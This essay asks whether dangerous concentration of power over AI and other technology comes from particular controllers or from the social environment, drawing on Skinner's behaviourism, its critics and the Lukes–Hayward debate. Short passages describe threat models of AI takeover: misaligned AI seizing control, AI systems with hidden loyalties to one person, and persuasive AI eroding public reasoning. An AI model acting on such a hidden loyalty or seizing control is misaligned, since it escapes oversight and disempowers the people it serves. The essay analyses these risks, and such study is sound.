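# Is control over powerful technology a matter of who holds it or of the social environment around them?

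## The two views and how to tell them apart

People disagree about where the danger lies in technologies that let some people direct the lives of many others. One view places it in identifiable people who may seize or misuse the technology. The other places it in the institutions, incentives and competition that shape the behaviour of whoever is in charge. The psychologist B. F. Skinner defended the second view, arguing that "Who is to control?" is a mistaken question. The dispute now centres on artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers fear that a small group will use AI to seize power, while others fear that most people will lose their influence without anyone taking it from them.

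### One decision, described twice

In a hypothetical but realistic case, the head of a leading AI company must decide whether to release a finished model that her own staff consider risky. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that many employees of these two leading American developers doubted that their companies could safely release their most powerful models. The report relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources.

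One view is that control depends on who holds the technology. She decides how much testing is enough, which safeguards to fit and whether to hold the model back, and another person in her position might decide differently. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks much depends on such decisions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developers install and how they test them. His company had just postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and he said that no incident had forced the delay. Some of the employees who spoke to Mills also thought much depended on executives, but feared they would choose profits over safety.

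The same decision can also be described by its surroundings. Her rivals are close behind. Amodei wrote in the essay that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that cheaper open-weight models, which customers can run on their own machines, trail the best closed American ones by just over four months. Her investors have also paid for growth. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). And she has little legal assurance that others will wait if she does. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, noted that individual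 states had led on regulation while Washington argued over whether federal law should override them.

Not all of these pressures favour release. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay. One morning's price is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that investors always want speed.

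Both descriptions fit the same facts. They differ over what would have to change for the decision to come out differently.

### The terms

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) defines power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even against resistance. The definition is adapted from the sociologist Max Weber, who wrote of the probability that a person can carry out his own will although others resist. Under both definitions, only an actor that wants something can have power. A competitive market shapes what people do but favours no outcome, so it has no power in this sense. "Control" can serve as a wider term for any shaping of behaviour, intended or not.

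A particular controller is an identifiable person or small group whose decisions direct a technology and, through it, other people. Control is diffuse when institutions, incentives, competition and custom shape behaviour without anyone directing the whole. A person's social environment consists of the rules, rewards, penalties and expectations that other people and institutions attach to what that person does. For the head of the AI company, it includes safety law, the share price, the board that can dismiss her and the engineers who may resign. All of these come from people, but the control is diffuse because none of those people directs the rest.

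Power is concentrated when a few actors can make the important decisions and the rest cannot check them. Concentration comes in degrees, and the world is some way from the extreme. *Extreme power concentration*, an article from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, points out that over two billion people live in electoral democracies and that no company earns as much as 1% of world output. Stead and Hobbs call concentration "extreme" only when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor or group uses it to disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

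### Each view at its strongest

Supporters of the controller view can grant that the environment restrained leaders in the past. Their strongest argument is that AI removes this restraint. Large undertakings have always needed many willing people. An 80,000 Hours article by Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, gives figures of 130,000 for the Manhattan Project at its peak and 1.5 million for Amazon today. Each of these people could refuse, leak or leave, so whoever was in charge had to keep them persuaded. AI systems built to obey need no persuading. Leaders who use them meet far less resistance to their aims, so it matters more who the leader is. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar gave the example of an AI company head who has a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person, built into systems that the company later supplies to a government and its army.

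This argument holds only if the systems reliably obey the person who commands them and that person's lead is large enough that other people's AI cannot act as a check. If competition stays strong and rivals catch up quickly, capability stays spread out and some of the restraint remains.

The environmental view does not depend on leaders being wicked or weak. A company head who waits while her rivals release may lose customers, staff and capital to them, and her board may replace her. After enough rounds of this, the people in charge are those whose behavior suits the competitive conditions. The same reasoning applies to governments. 80,000 Hours observes that a democratic government has an economic motive to look after its citizens, because healthy and contented people work more and pay more tax. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue, that motive would weaken whichever party held office,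 even if nobody had planned it.

Much depends on whether well-meaning people in power could resist such incentives. Readers debated this in the comments on an online post by Hadshar (2025), *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*. One suggested that AI would create so much wealth that even a mildly altruistic owner could provide for everyone else with perhaps a millionth of their fortune. Another replied that power over people who cannot retaliate corrupts most of those who hold it, and that the poor might just as easily end up under someone less kind. A third cited Norway, which grew rich from oil without becoming markedly more authoritarian, but conceded that it is a single country and that oil income is far from its whole economy.

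Norway is a problem for a crude version of the environmental view, in which material incentives determine everything, but it gives little support to the controller view. The commenter's argument was about countries that are already democracies when the money arrives, and established institutions are as much a part of the social environment as revenue is.

### Cause, responsibility and remedy

People on both sides often treat three questions as one: what causes concentration of control, who is responsible for it, and where intervention works best. A person can accept the social environment as the answer to one of these questions and reject it as the answer to the others.

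Amodei draws on both views. He sees the causes in both the choices of the people who build AI and those of the societies that govern it, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) had already warned in September that commercial incentives spur a race to the bottom. He places responsibility on the particular company. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as saying that AI companies should answer for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, in proportion to their fault. But he looks to the environment for remedies. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he argues that compliance has to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicines, because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public.

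This is consistent. A driver who speeds through a village is at fault even if the wide, straight road encourages speeding, and a speed bump may still do more good than a fine.

Other combinations are just as coherent. 80,000 Hours takes deliberate plotters very seriously as a cause, yet many of the measures it lists, such as audits for secret loyalties, protection for whistleblowers, and wider access to the best systems, would change the conditions in which plotters work. Someone who blames competition might still think it quickest to persuade the people who run the leading companies, because there are so few of them.

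Mistakes arise when people treat an answer to one question as an answer to the next. "The market left us no choice" is a claim about causes, but it is also used as an excuse. The excuse may be partly good. Mowshowitz remarks that Anthropic is sometimes forced into an action, right or wrong, in ways that outsiders cannot easily see. But pressure comes in degrees, and a leader who had room to refuse is still responsible for not refusing. The opposite mistake is to say "He is to blame, so remove him", which infers the remedy from who is responsible. If his successor faces the same rivals, investors and laws, removing him may be just but change very little.

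### Deliberate or emergent, sudden or gradual

Hadshar sorts the possible routes to extreme concentration of power into a two-by-two grid. One axis shows who ends up with the power, humans or AI systems. The other shows how they get it, either through deliberate power-seeking or through emergent dynamics, where the system as a whole produces a result that no one in it was aiming for.

An AI-enabled coup, in which AI does the work that formerly took many cooperating people, is a case of humans deliberately seeking power. Misaligned AI systems that seize control for themselves are the deliberate case on the AI side, and gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence as AI replaces people throughout society, is the emergent one. The emergent case on the human side is easy to overlook. The same gradual process could take influence from most people but leave a few with enormous power that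 they never plotted to get.

Hadshar treats both axes as spectrums and expects most real cases to contain some of each ingredient. She does not assume that any corner is worse than the others. She also has a reservation about the whole scheme, because disempowerment might end in what she calls a power shift, where power stays spread among many holders, none of them human. Most people would then have lost control of their future without power being concentrated.

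Hadshar calls a concentration of power "deliberate" rather than "emergent" if it is a good model of events to imagine some actor consciously trying to bring it about. One commenter argued that every system that survives seeks power in some sense, so the vertical axis should simply measure time, with "deliberate" meaning sudden and "emergent" meaning slow. Hadshar accepts that speed and intention tend to go together, but she gives two cases in which they don't. In the first, a cabal of politicians follows a ten-year plan to wear a democracy down into a dictatorship and then seize power over the rest of the world, which is slow but deliberate. In the second, AI with extraordinary powers of persuasion arrives before any defence against it, and competing companies fail to agree not to deploy it. Public reasoning collapses within months, though nobody intended it.

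Speed and intention call for different precautions. Speed determines how long everyone else has to react. If someone intends the outcome, investigators can look for evidence of a plan. They might uncover the ten-year plot, for example, through its messages, payments or tampered software. In the persuasion case there is no plot to uncover, and every company involved might pass an inspection for bad faith.

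### The substitution test

One way to compare the two views on a given case is a substitution test, which changes one factor, either the person who holds the technology or the environment around them, and keeps the other the same. If changing only one of the two factors affects the outcome, that is evidence that this factor explains it.

The figures below continue the example of the risky model. They are invented and give the percent chance that company A releases it within a year.

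| Company A (invented figures) | Weak competition | Fierce competition |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious leader | 10 | 15 |
| Reckless leader | 80 | 85 |

At company A, replacing the cautious leader with the reckless one adds 70 points, however strong the competition is, while fiercer competition adds 5. The outcome there depends mainly on the leader, so it is right to ask who is in charge.

Company B's figures are also invented. Under a cautious leader, the chance of release is 10% when competition is weak and 80% when it is fierce. Under a reckless leader, the chances are 15% and 85%. Here the environment explains nearly all the variation, and a campaign to replace the head of the company would lower the chance of release by 5 percentage points at most.

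At company C, the chance is again 10% with a cautious leader and weak competition. A reckless leader alone raises it to 15%, as does fierce competition alone. Together they raise it to 85%. If the two effects added up, the chance would be only 20%. The other 65 points come from the combination, so they can't be divided between the leader and the competition. It is still easy to see what would help, since either a more cautious leader or weaker competition would lower the chance from 85% to 15%.

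The test can mislead when either factor alone raises the chance almost as much as both together. Suppose that at company D the chance is 10% with neither recklessness nor fierce competition, 80% with either one alone, and 85% with both. Someone who starts with both and removes only one sees a drop of 5 points and may decide that neither matters, even though removing both would lower the chance to 10%. Avoiding this mistake requires comparing all four combinations. Usually only one of them has happened, so the other three have to be estimated from similar cases.

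The effects of the leader and the environment are not always easy to separate, because boards under pressure may pick bolder leaders and leaders may alter the competition they face. Amodei says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This is his account of his own firm's influence, but if it is even partly right, a change of leader at one company also changes the environment of the others.

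The answer depends on which outcome we are trying to explain. A six-week delay changes when one company's model is ready, and the person in charge may fully explain that change. But when rivals are only a few months apart, the same delay may not affect whether some company releases an equally powerful model within the year.

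## Skinner's argument that "Who is to control?" is the wrong question

Skinner (1904–90) studied how the consequences of an action affect whether laboratory animals and people repeat it. He thought his findings applied equally to governments, employers, teachers and priests. In his view, people who ask who should hold power over others misunderstand what makes anyone use power well or badly. In terms of the substitution test, he expected changing the environment to matter far more than changing the person.

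### The argument in six steps

Skinner first set out the argument in the last chapter of *Science and Human Behavior* (1953, reissued in 2014). He added an account of control by reward in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971). In "The Question of Control", a chapter of *About Behaviorism* (1974), he called "Who is to control?" an age-old mistake.

The books share a small technical vocabulary. A reinforcer is a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more likely to recur, as food does for a hungry animal. An aversive condition is one that a person or animal acts to end or avoid, such as a hot sun, a whipping or the threat of one. Contingencies are the relations between particular behaviours and the consequences that follow them. Countercontrol is what people do to escape or weaken their controllers, such as emigrating, resigning, striking, revolting or voting a government out.

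With these terms, the argument runs as follows.

1. What people do depends on their genes and on the consequences that their behaviour has had in the past.
2. Controlling other people is also behaviour, so it too depends on its consequences for the controller.
3. Many of those consequences come from the people under control, who may comply, escape or strike back, or from outsiders who act for them.
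4. A ruler who treats people well does so because of such consequences. Calling the ruler benevolent describes the behaviour without explaining it.
5. A new ruler who faces the same consequences will therefore tend to treat people in the same way.
6. Anyone who wants to prevent the misuse of control should change the conditions under which people control others, instead of looking for a better controller.

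Skinner's example for the second step is a slave driver. The slave works to end the whipping, and his work reinforces the driver's use of the whip. Influence runs both ways even in the laboratory. In a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Beyond Freedom and Dignity. Chapter 8* (2022), Skinner wrote that a scientist's apparatus controls a pigeon, but the pigeon also exerts control. The sixth step is close to his own words in another extract published by the Foundation, where he wrote that anyone who wants to prevent the misuse of power should examine the contingencies that act on the controller rather than the controller. He never spelled out the fifth step, but he needs it to get from the fourth to the sixth.

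Skinner's reason for rejecting the question changed. In 1953 he called "Who should control?" spurious until someone specifies the consequences by which to judge the answer. If what counts is the long-term survival of the group, the question becomes who should control if the culture is to survive. He equated this with asking who will control in the group that does survive, which nobody can predict with any certainty. The equivalence is doubtful. A group may survive in spite of its rulers, because it has weak neighbours or good harvests, and Skinner himself warned that a culture's temporary survival does not prove that the culture is good. By 1974 he objected more simply that the question directs attention to an individual, when the explanation lies in the world that the individual lives in.

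The fifth step is the weakest. By Skinner's own first premise, behaviour depends on a person's whole history, and two people who come to the same office have different histories. If one grew up where cruelty was punished and the other where it led to promotion, they may govern differently for years under identical laws. Skinner could still attribute the difference to the environment, because an earlier environment formed each of them. But only the surroundings of the office stay the same when one ruler replaces another. If a ruler's past also affects how they govern, the choice of ruler matters too, even in a world where everything has a cause.

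Skinner had a practical reason for working on institutions. He wrote that any effect on an individual disappears when that person dies, whereas cultures last much longer. That is a good reason to prefer lasting remedies, but it does not show that the individual makes no difference in the meantime.

In 1953 Skinner called it useless to praise or blame people for what their genes and surroundings make them do. Christianity Today's *Manipulation or Motivation* quotes him as blaming young people's bad behaviour on "defective social environments in homes, schools, factories, and elsewhere". But blame is itself a consequence that other people attach to behaviour, so if rulers respond to consequences, holding them responsible may be one of the better ways to restrain them. By 1974 Skinner had moved closer to this view, treating a person's responsibility as the fact that others will criticise or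 punish certain conduct.

### People who cannot strike back

Skinner's main evidence for the fourth step, in *About Behaviorism*, concerns five groups that have often been mistreated: the very young, the aged, prisoners, and people then called psychotic and retarded. He attributed their mistreatment to the absence of countercontrol rather than, as is usual, to a lack of compassion in the people in charge of them. He argued that small children and old people are too weak to protest, police power restrains prisoners, and the other two groups cannot organise or act effectively. Little improves, he wrote, until someone introduces countercontrol from outside, usually through penalties. He made a similar claim about the very wealthy, who he said met little resistance to how they used their wealth until the nineteenth century.

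The pattern is suggestive, but Skinner gave no rates of mistreatment and did not compare institutions. The five settings may have other things in common, such as low pay or isolation from public view. A better test would follow the same carers before and after an inspector began to visit. If treatment improved, the new consequences would be the likely cause.

Infants are a difficult case for Skinner's argument, because many parents treat them well even though infants cannot sue or vote. He wrote that countercontrol was probably not the only reason for good treatment, that people can reward each other's kindness, and that humans may inherit a tendency to care for their young. But he also claimed that benevolence and compassion are lacking wherever countercontrol is lacking, which contradicts those concessions. A more cautious claim is that countercontrol improves treatment on average, but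 some people behave well without it.

Skinner also has to explain why outsiders protect these groups. A campaigner for prisoners' rights usually isn't a prisoner and gains nothing from better cells. Skinner would look for the reward in the campaigner's own circle, perhaps in the approval of friends. If he is right, helpless people are safe only in a culture that already rewards those who defend them.

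### The lottery

People resist control when they notice that it hurts them, but Skinner saw that control by reward often goes unnoticed. He gave the example of a state lottery. A government that needs money can tax its citizens, who must pay or face punishment. They may respond by moving away or voting for another party. If the government sells lottery tickets instead, it can raise the same sum, though not necessarily from the same people, and the buyers feel that they are doing as they like. Skinner remarked that the only opponents are people who object to gambling in general and seldom gamble themselves.

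People keep playing lotteries because wins come after an unpredictable number of tickets, an arrangement psychologists call a variable-ratio schedule. Behaviour rewarded this way can persist through long runs of losses, as it does in compulsive gamblers.

Other cases are harder to judge. In the 1930s the American government wanted farmers to grow less. It could not constitutionally compel them, so it paid them for what they agreed not to produce. The Supreme Court first ruled that an unlimited power to grant or withhold benefits is a power to coerce. It later changed its mind, reasoning that treating temptation as coercion would cause endless legal difficulties. It is similarly unclear whether prisoners are coerced when they volunteer for dangerous drug trials in return for a shorter sentence, since the state imposed the sentence.

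Skinner did not object to reward as such. He thought it an improvement that wages had replaced the whip and that teachers were learning to do without threats. But he thought the real danger was a form of slavery so well designed that the slaves never revolt, and he worried about rewards whose harm comes later. For example, a government might supply sport, drink and gambling to keep people from leaving, which keeps them within reach of its punishments.

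The lottery leaves the first two steps of his argument intact. A government that switches from taxes to tickets to avoid unrest is responding to consequences, just as he would predict. But the example badly weakens countercontrol as a safeguard. Rulers who treat people well only because they fear resistance lose that reason if they can prevent resistance by other means, and a lack of protest is then no evidence that people are treated well.

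Later behaviour analysts have not removed this limit. In *Countercontrol in behavior analysis*, Delprato (2002) defended Skinner's concept as scientifically supported and wanted colleagues to use it more, but he defined countercontrol as escaping or avoiding aversive conditions that other people create. This definition excludes a pleasant arrangement until its harmful effects appear, and by then the people who could have resisted may no longer be able to.

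The political theorist Peter Stillman raised the same problem in *The Limits of Behaviorism*. He argued that if countercontrol means only that controllers must keep the masses happy, Skinner has not solved the problem of the happy slave, which Skinner accused earlier writers on freedom of neglecting. Stillman also quotes a 1972 interview in which Skinner admitted that he had not quite understood the limitations of control and countercontrol. In a later passage, which appears in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society. Chapter 17* (2020), Skinner wrote that countercontrol leads at best to an "uneasy equilibrium". He thought that going further required someone to design a culture with more than the immediate interests of both sides in mind.

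### What else might restrain a controller

Skinner had considered other restraints in 1953. He quickly dismissed the idea that people are free agents whom no technique can control, arguing that much influence works without force and that better knowledge would make it more effective.

Skinner gave more attention to people who refuse to control others, such as the psychotherapist Carl Rogers. In 1948 Rogers had warned that therapists who judge a patient's needs and set the goals of treatment gain a subtle control over that person. He thought good intentions made the danger worse, because people would be less likely to realise what they were accepting. He wanted therapists to do less and let patients find their own solutions. Skinner replied that refusing control leaves it to others. He argued that a patient who finds an answer "within himself" is drawing on family, school and religion, and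 that a patient with a damaging past may find no acceptable answer there. He added that minimal government works only where other institutions supply the control that the state does not.

Skinner's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a person left alone is free of influence. It does not fully answer Rogers, who worried about a self-selected profession shaping the values of thousands of war veterans. Even if everyone is equally a product of their surroundings, being influenced a little by each of a hundred unconnected people is different from being influenced a great deal by a single profession.

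Skinner saw merit in dividing control among agencies with too little in common to combine. He gave the example of cigarette companies, whose advertising largely cancels out when they compete over brands but might have a much greater effect if they spent the same money persuading people to smoke more. He also wanted knowledge about behaviour distributed as widely as possible, so that no single agency could keep it for its own use. But he acknowledged that many small exploiters may take as much as one large one, and attract less notice.

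A government can also limit others' control, for instance by banning private violence or restricting how rich people use their money. But a government strong enough to do this can misuse its power, and Skinner acknowledged that preventing such misuse remains a problem.

Both remedies change the conditions under which people control others, so they fit the sixth step. They also show that it is reasonable to ask "who", because whether one agency holds control or twenty do is a question about who holds it.

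Skinner's safeguard against despotism relied on the controller's long-term interest. He argued that a rich man's wealth depends on the productivity of the people he controls, that a government that stupefies its citizens with propaganda has to manage with ignorant citizens, and that slavery eventually costs more than it yields. A science of behaviour would make rulers more aware of these distant consequences and more likely to act on them. According to Time's *Skinner's Utopia*, he thought the Nazis' reliance on punishment had doomed them, because people who suffer such control are "out to get you". He also proposed making the controller a member of the group under control.

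Neither proposal offers much protection. Stillman notes that Skinner, discussing India, conceded elsewhere that a maharaja and his descendants might rule through superstition and ignorance for centuries. A correction that takes centuries does not help the people who die before it comes. The safeguard also works only while rulers live off their subjects' work. Every king is a member of his own kingdom, but membership restrains him only if he has to live under the rules he makes for others.

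Skinner argued that science itself provides a further check, because scientists work under conditions that limit immediate personal gain and their colleagues quickly test what they publish. Watts (1975) replied in *B. F. Skinner and the Technological Control of Social Behavior* that these safeguards would probably not apply once political and administrative authorities used the technology. This objection holds even if we accept Skinner's premise that consequences shape behaviour. An official with a secret programme publishes nothing and may be able to dismiss his critics, so he faces different consequences from a scientist and will behave differently. Skinner had conceded in 1953 that a science of behaviour contains no means of controlling its use, and gave Nazi Germany as an example.

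Stillman, in the same journal, found no effective countercontrol in Skinner's proposals and traced the problem to the word "control". If control means complete manipulation, the subjects cannot resist, but if it means only influence, the designers can no longer deliver all the benefits Skinner promised, although the subjects can resist. This choice is too stark, because designers might have enough influence to improve schools while voters could still remove them. Still, the more effective the techniques become, the less their subjects can do to check the people who use them.

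### Whether the theory excludes tyranny

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in *The Case Against B.F. Skinner* (1971) that Skinner's theory had too little content to support any politics. In the laboratory, a reinforcer is precisely defined as something that makes the behaviour that led to it more frequent. Chomsky objected that Skinner, when discussing society, used the word for almost anything that people enjoy. He concluded that Skinner's statements about society are false if the word keeps its strict meaning, and that otherwise they only restate ordinary remarks in vaguer terms.

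If kind rulers are said to find kindness reinforcing and cruel rulers to find cruelty reinforcing, the word "reinforcing" explains neither group's behavior. Skinner's account can explain a ruler's benevolence only if an observer can identify the relevant consequences before seeing how the ruler behaves. This is often possible for countercontrol. For example, an observer can check whether prisoners have access to a court without first knowing how the guards treat them.

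Chomsky also thought that Skinner could not account for persuasion. A doctor may convince a smoker to stop by explaining the risk of lung cancer. The explanation works because its parts fit together, and mentioning pleasant and unpleasant things in a random order would not have the same effect. If arguments can change what people do, they can change what a ruler does even if every law and penalty stays the same.

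Chomsky's most provocative example was a well-run concentration camp where the inmates spy on one another and all obey, so the guards never have to punish anyone. He claimed that Skinner's scheme contains no objection to such a place. This is unfair to Skinner, who counted the threat of punishment as aversive whether or not anyone carries it out. Chomsky himself quotes a sentence in which Skinner said that only people in physical restraint are less free than people under such a threat. Stillman, who was critical of Skinner's politics, also judged that Chomsky misunderstood or misrepresented Skinner at several points.

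A milder example is a stronger objection to Skinner's argument. Suppose an authority punishes nobody for dissent but gives good jobs and promotions only to people who say what it approves of. Chomsky thought that Skinner's principles would permit this, and the case closely resembles the lottery. Skinner could answer that a society without critics becomes less inventive and eventually suffers, but this prediction about long-run effects may be wrong in a particular case. Chomsky and the libertarians he defended objected to the arrangement even if it lasted and prospered.

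### Who designs the environment?

The writer C. S. Lewis had worried about the designers before any of these books appeared. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he argued that humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others, with nature as the instrument. Once that power extended to human nature, he thought, a few planners could decide what later generations would want. They would have nothing to guide them, because they would regard every existing motive and standard as something to redesign.

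Skinner later quoted Lewis and accepted that design means some people shape others, which he thought inevitable as cultures evolve. He wanted to abolish the belief in an inner person who acts independently of any cause. His position leaves open which people will do the shaping and what they will aim at.

In his 1956 exchange with Skinner in the journal *Science*, Rogers argued that someone has to choose a purpose before a science of behaviour can serve it, and that the science cannot make that choice. Skinner's answer was survival, and he compared wanting mankind to survive with wanting to breathe. Stillman objected that survival was no such reflex for Socrates or Thomas More. Their deaths show that people can put other things above their own lives, but not that such people are indifferent to whether their community survives. Skinner's admission, which Stillman also quotes, is more telling.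 He said there is no good reason why anyone should care about the survival of their culture, and added only that a culture is worse off if it fails to convince its members that there is one.

Stillman also found a regress. Much of any person's environment is other people's behaviour. To change how one person acts, a designer must change how those others act, which means changing their environments too, and so on without end.

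The regress of controllers is not a problem if the question is about causes, because every controller is the product of earlier events and nobody has to find the first one. Skinner said in 1953 that no person or thing deserves to be called a prime mover. He saw the culture as a set of practices that evolve, some by accident and some by design, and rejected any appeal to a group mind or will. He did say that a culture has power, as do some structural theorists who think power can exist without a powerful agent.

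Anyone deciding what to do next still has to answer the question of who controls the controllers, because at any moment only some people can rewrite a law or a budget. Stillman points out that *About Behaviorism* calls for explicit design only a page before it tells readers to look to the culture instead of the individual, and explicit design requires somebody to do it.

He also argued that if the culture controls people completely, Skinner's appeals to his readers are pointless. That does not follow, because a book can change what its readers do whether or not everything has a cause, just as a weather forecast changes who carries an umbrella. But this reply raises a problem for Skinner. If designers are among the causes of what happens, then replacing one designer with another may also make a difference.

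The solution is for people to design one another's conditions, so that nobody is in charge of everyone else. Voters can dismiss legislators, legislators fund the courts, and the courts can stop a minister from cancelling an election. Stillman similarly recommended that people learn the techniques and manage their own affairs. He thought spreading this knowledge would probably be easier, cheaper and less risky than giving a few planners full control. But such an arrangement lasts only while each part can restrain the others, and it matters a great deal who the minister is if the minister can ignore the courts.

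### The argument without behaviourism

Someone who rejects Skinner's psychology can still use much of his argument. *Skinner's One Ring To Rule Culture*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, grants that operant conditioning, the shaping of behaviour by its consequences, now looks far less promising than it did in 1971, but suggests that a better social science, perhaps economics, could replace it in Skinner's programme. The new premise would be that people who control others weigh what they expect to gain and lose. Laws, rivals and the people under control determine many of the possible losses, so changing those losses will change how controllers behave.

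This version can allow for beliefs, intentions and free choice, so it avoids most of Chomsky's objections to Skinner's psychology. Chomsky accepted that threats and rewards can control behaviour, but denied that this makes free choice an illusion.

It also handles the lottery better. For Skinner, only past consequences can affect what people do now. If people act on what they expect, they can object to an arrangement before it hurts them, provided they understand it. A voter who works out how much the average ticket loses can oppose the lottery without ever buying one.

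Restating the argument leaves open who should run the programme. The same blog post calls it risky to hand total social power to academic social scientists. It calls futarchy, a proposed form of government in which betting markets help choose policies, slightly more promising but also very risky.

Incentives also don't make everyone behave alike. A penalty that deters a ruler who wants a quiet retirement may not deter one who wants glory. We can use a simple model to see when such differences matter. Let *b* be what a carer gains by neglecting a patient, *p* the chance that someone finds out, and *c* what the carer would lose by being punished. The carer neglects the patient if *b* is greater than *p* × *c*.

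Suppose three carers would gain 40, 10 and −5 from neglecting their patients, and the punishment for it is a loss of 100. These figures are invented, and the last gain is negative because that carer would hate to do it. If nobody inspects the home, the expected penalty is zero and the first two carers neglect their patients. With a 20% chance of discovery, the expected penalty is 20 and only the first does. With a 50% chance, it is 50 and none does.

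Skinner's conclusion holds in the inspected home with the 50% chance of discovery, where it makes no difference which carer is on duty. In the home without inspections, a patient's treatment depends entirely on the carer. It would not if every carer gained from neglect, because then all of them would neglect their patients unless someone was checking. Skinner's remarks about the five groups come close to assuming this, but many people look after helpless relatives well when nobody is watching.

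## Whether there can be power without a powerful agent

Skinner wrote that a culture has power, but under the definition that Stead and Hobbs adapt from Weber, only an actor that wants something can have power. Political theorists disagree about which usage is better. The dispute is partly about words, but the answer also affects whom people hold responsible when an arrangement that nobody designed harms many people.

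The political scientist Clarissa Hayward and the sociologist Steven Lukes set out the two positions in a dialogue, *Nobody to Shoot?* The title comes from John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath*, in which a tenant farmer threatens to shoot the man who is about to flatten his home with a tractor. The driver answers that another man would soon take his place, and that the bank gave the order and gets its own orders from the East. The farmer asks whom he can shoot, and the driver says there may be nobody.

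Hayward and Lukes agree that structures don't fix everything people do and that power includes more than conscious, intended acts. They disagree about cases in which social rules and habits clearly limit someone's life but no identifiable person seems responsible.

### Lukes: the powerful could have acted otherwise

Lukes begins with the philosopher Peter Morriss, who gave three reasons people need the concept of power. They want to know who can help or hinder them. For example, the CIA needs to know whom to bribe. They also want to know whom to hold responsible for what happens. Finally, they want to evaluate societies by asking how far citizens are free from the power of others and able to meet their own needs. Lukes thinks all three purposes call for identifiable agents, whether individuals or groups.

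Lukes has a broad idea of what powerful agents do. They can have power that they never use, and they can harm people without meaning to or by failing to act. They can win an open dispute, keep a subject off the agenda, or influence what people want and believe so that they accept arrangements that are bad for them. But to have power, an agent must be able to act differently. Lukes calls someone powerless if their circumstances leave only one course open, because they merely pass on the effects of those circumstances.

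He argues that to say someone has power over an outcome is partly to hold that person answerable for it, and nobody is answerable for something they could not have affected. So where no one could have made a difference, there is constraint but no power. This argument is convincing when the purpose is to praise or blame, but less convincing when the purpose is to evaluate a society. Someone who wants to know whether a society treats tenants fairly can count the limits on tenants' choices before asking who, if anyone, set them.

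### Housing in American cities

Lukes uses housing as an example in *Power: A Radical View*. Poor people and black people in older American cities often cannot find decent, affordable homes. A landlord who turns away black tenants is an obvious case of power. Lukes also counts it as power when an official could have eased the shortage but never noticed it. To the extent that the shortage results from many renters, buyers and lenders each pursuing their own interests, he attributes it to structure rather than power.

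Hayward replies by tracing where those interests came from. In the 1930s the American government set up the Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages. Down payments and interest rates fell, borrowers got longer to repay, and many white working-class and middle-class families could buy a home for the first time. The agency gave favourable ratings only to homes in racially segregated neighbourhoods, and it recommended covenants, clauses in property deeds that kept black people out. Until the early 1960s it insured the mortgages on nearly a third of new American housing, but less than 2% of them went to African Americans. Lukes's account fits this stage well, because identifiable officials wrote the rules and could have written different ones.

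The rules also changed white families' interests, since their savings now depended on house prices in white neighbourhoods. The older cities lost factories and middle-class white families, along with the taxes they had paid, just as large numbers of African Americans were arriving from the rural South and needed cheap housing. Suburbs could set their own land-use rules and spend their taxes on their own residents. If a suburb bans apartment buildings, people who would have to rent there cannot move in, so they cannot vote against the ban. An official who wants to lift it answers to the homeowners who can vote, and has to compete with neighbouring suburbs for businesses and wealthy residents. By 2008, Hayward wrote, no American government agency still discriminated in mortgage lending, but the pattern remained.

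This later stage is difficult for Lukes. Suppose that 10,000 families who each paid $3,000 a year in local taxes leave a city, which then loses $30 million a year. If one family had stayed, the loss would have been only 0.01 per cent smaller. Each family could have acted otherwise without making a noticeable difference to the outcome.

Lukes accepts a structural explanation of why white families left. But he adds that politicians who could help to remedy the result, alone or in alliance, have power to that extent, even if they did nothing to cause it. This brings him close to Hayward, who asks theorists to study limits on freedom that are significant, unequal and remediable. Lukes would agree that someone has power if an existing person or organisation could remedy such a limit. They still differ over limits that nobody can remedy now but that people could remedy if they organised. For example,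 homeowners across a metropolitan region could together share out tax revenue or open the suburbs to renters, but there may be no organisation that acts for all of them.

Lukes sees no need to call such limits power, since people can study and fight them under another name. Hayward fears that without the word, people will see them as no one's concern. She imagines a follower of the economist Charles Tiebout, who argued in 1956 that dividing a region into many small governments lets residents choose their taxes and services by moving. The follower says there is nothing wrong with the resulting inequality because nobody intended it.

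American courts have reasoned in a similar way. According to Hayward, the Supreme Court under Earl Warren (chief justice from 1953 to 1969) would order a remedy for a pattern of discriminatory effects, whereas later courts required proof that a public agent intended to discriminate. This change is a good reason not to treat intention as a requirement for power, but it does not count against Lukes, who never required it.

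In *On power and responsibility*, Hayward (2006) proposed judging power relations by how far the people they affect can help shape them. By that standard, the suburb's ban is illegitimate no matter who is to blame for it, because the renters it keeps out have no say in it.

### Miliband and Poulantzas on the state

Two Marxists argued over a similar problem in the journal *New Left Review* between 1969 and 1976. Both thought the state in capitalist countries serves the owners of capital, but they disagreed about why.

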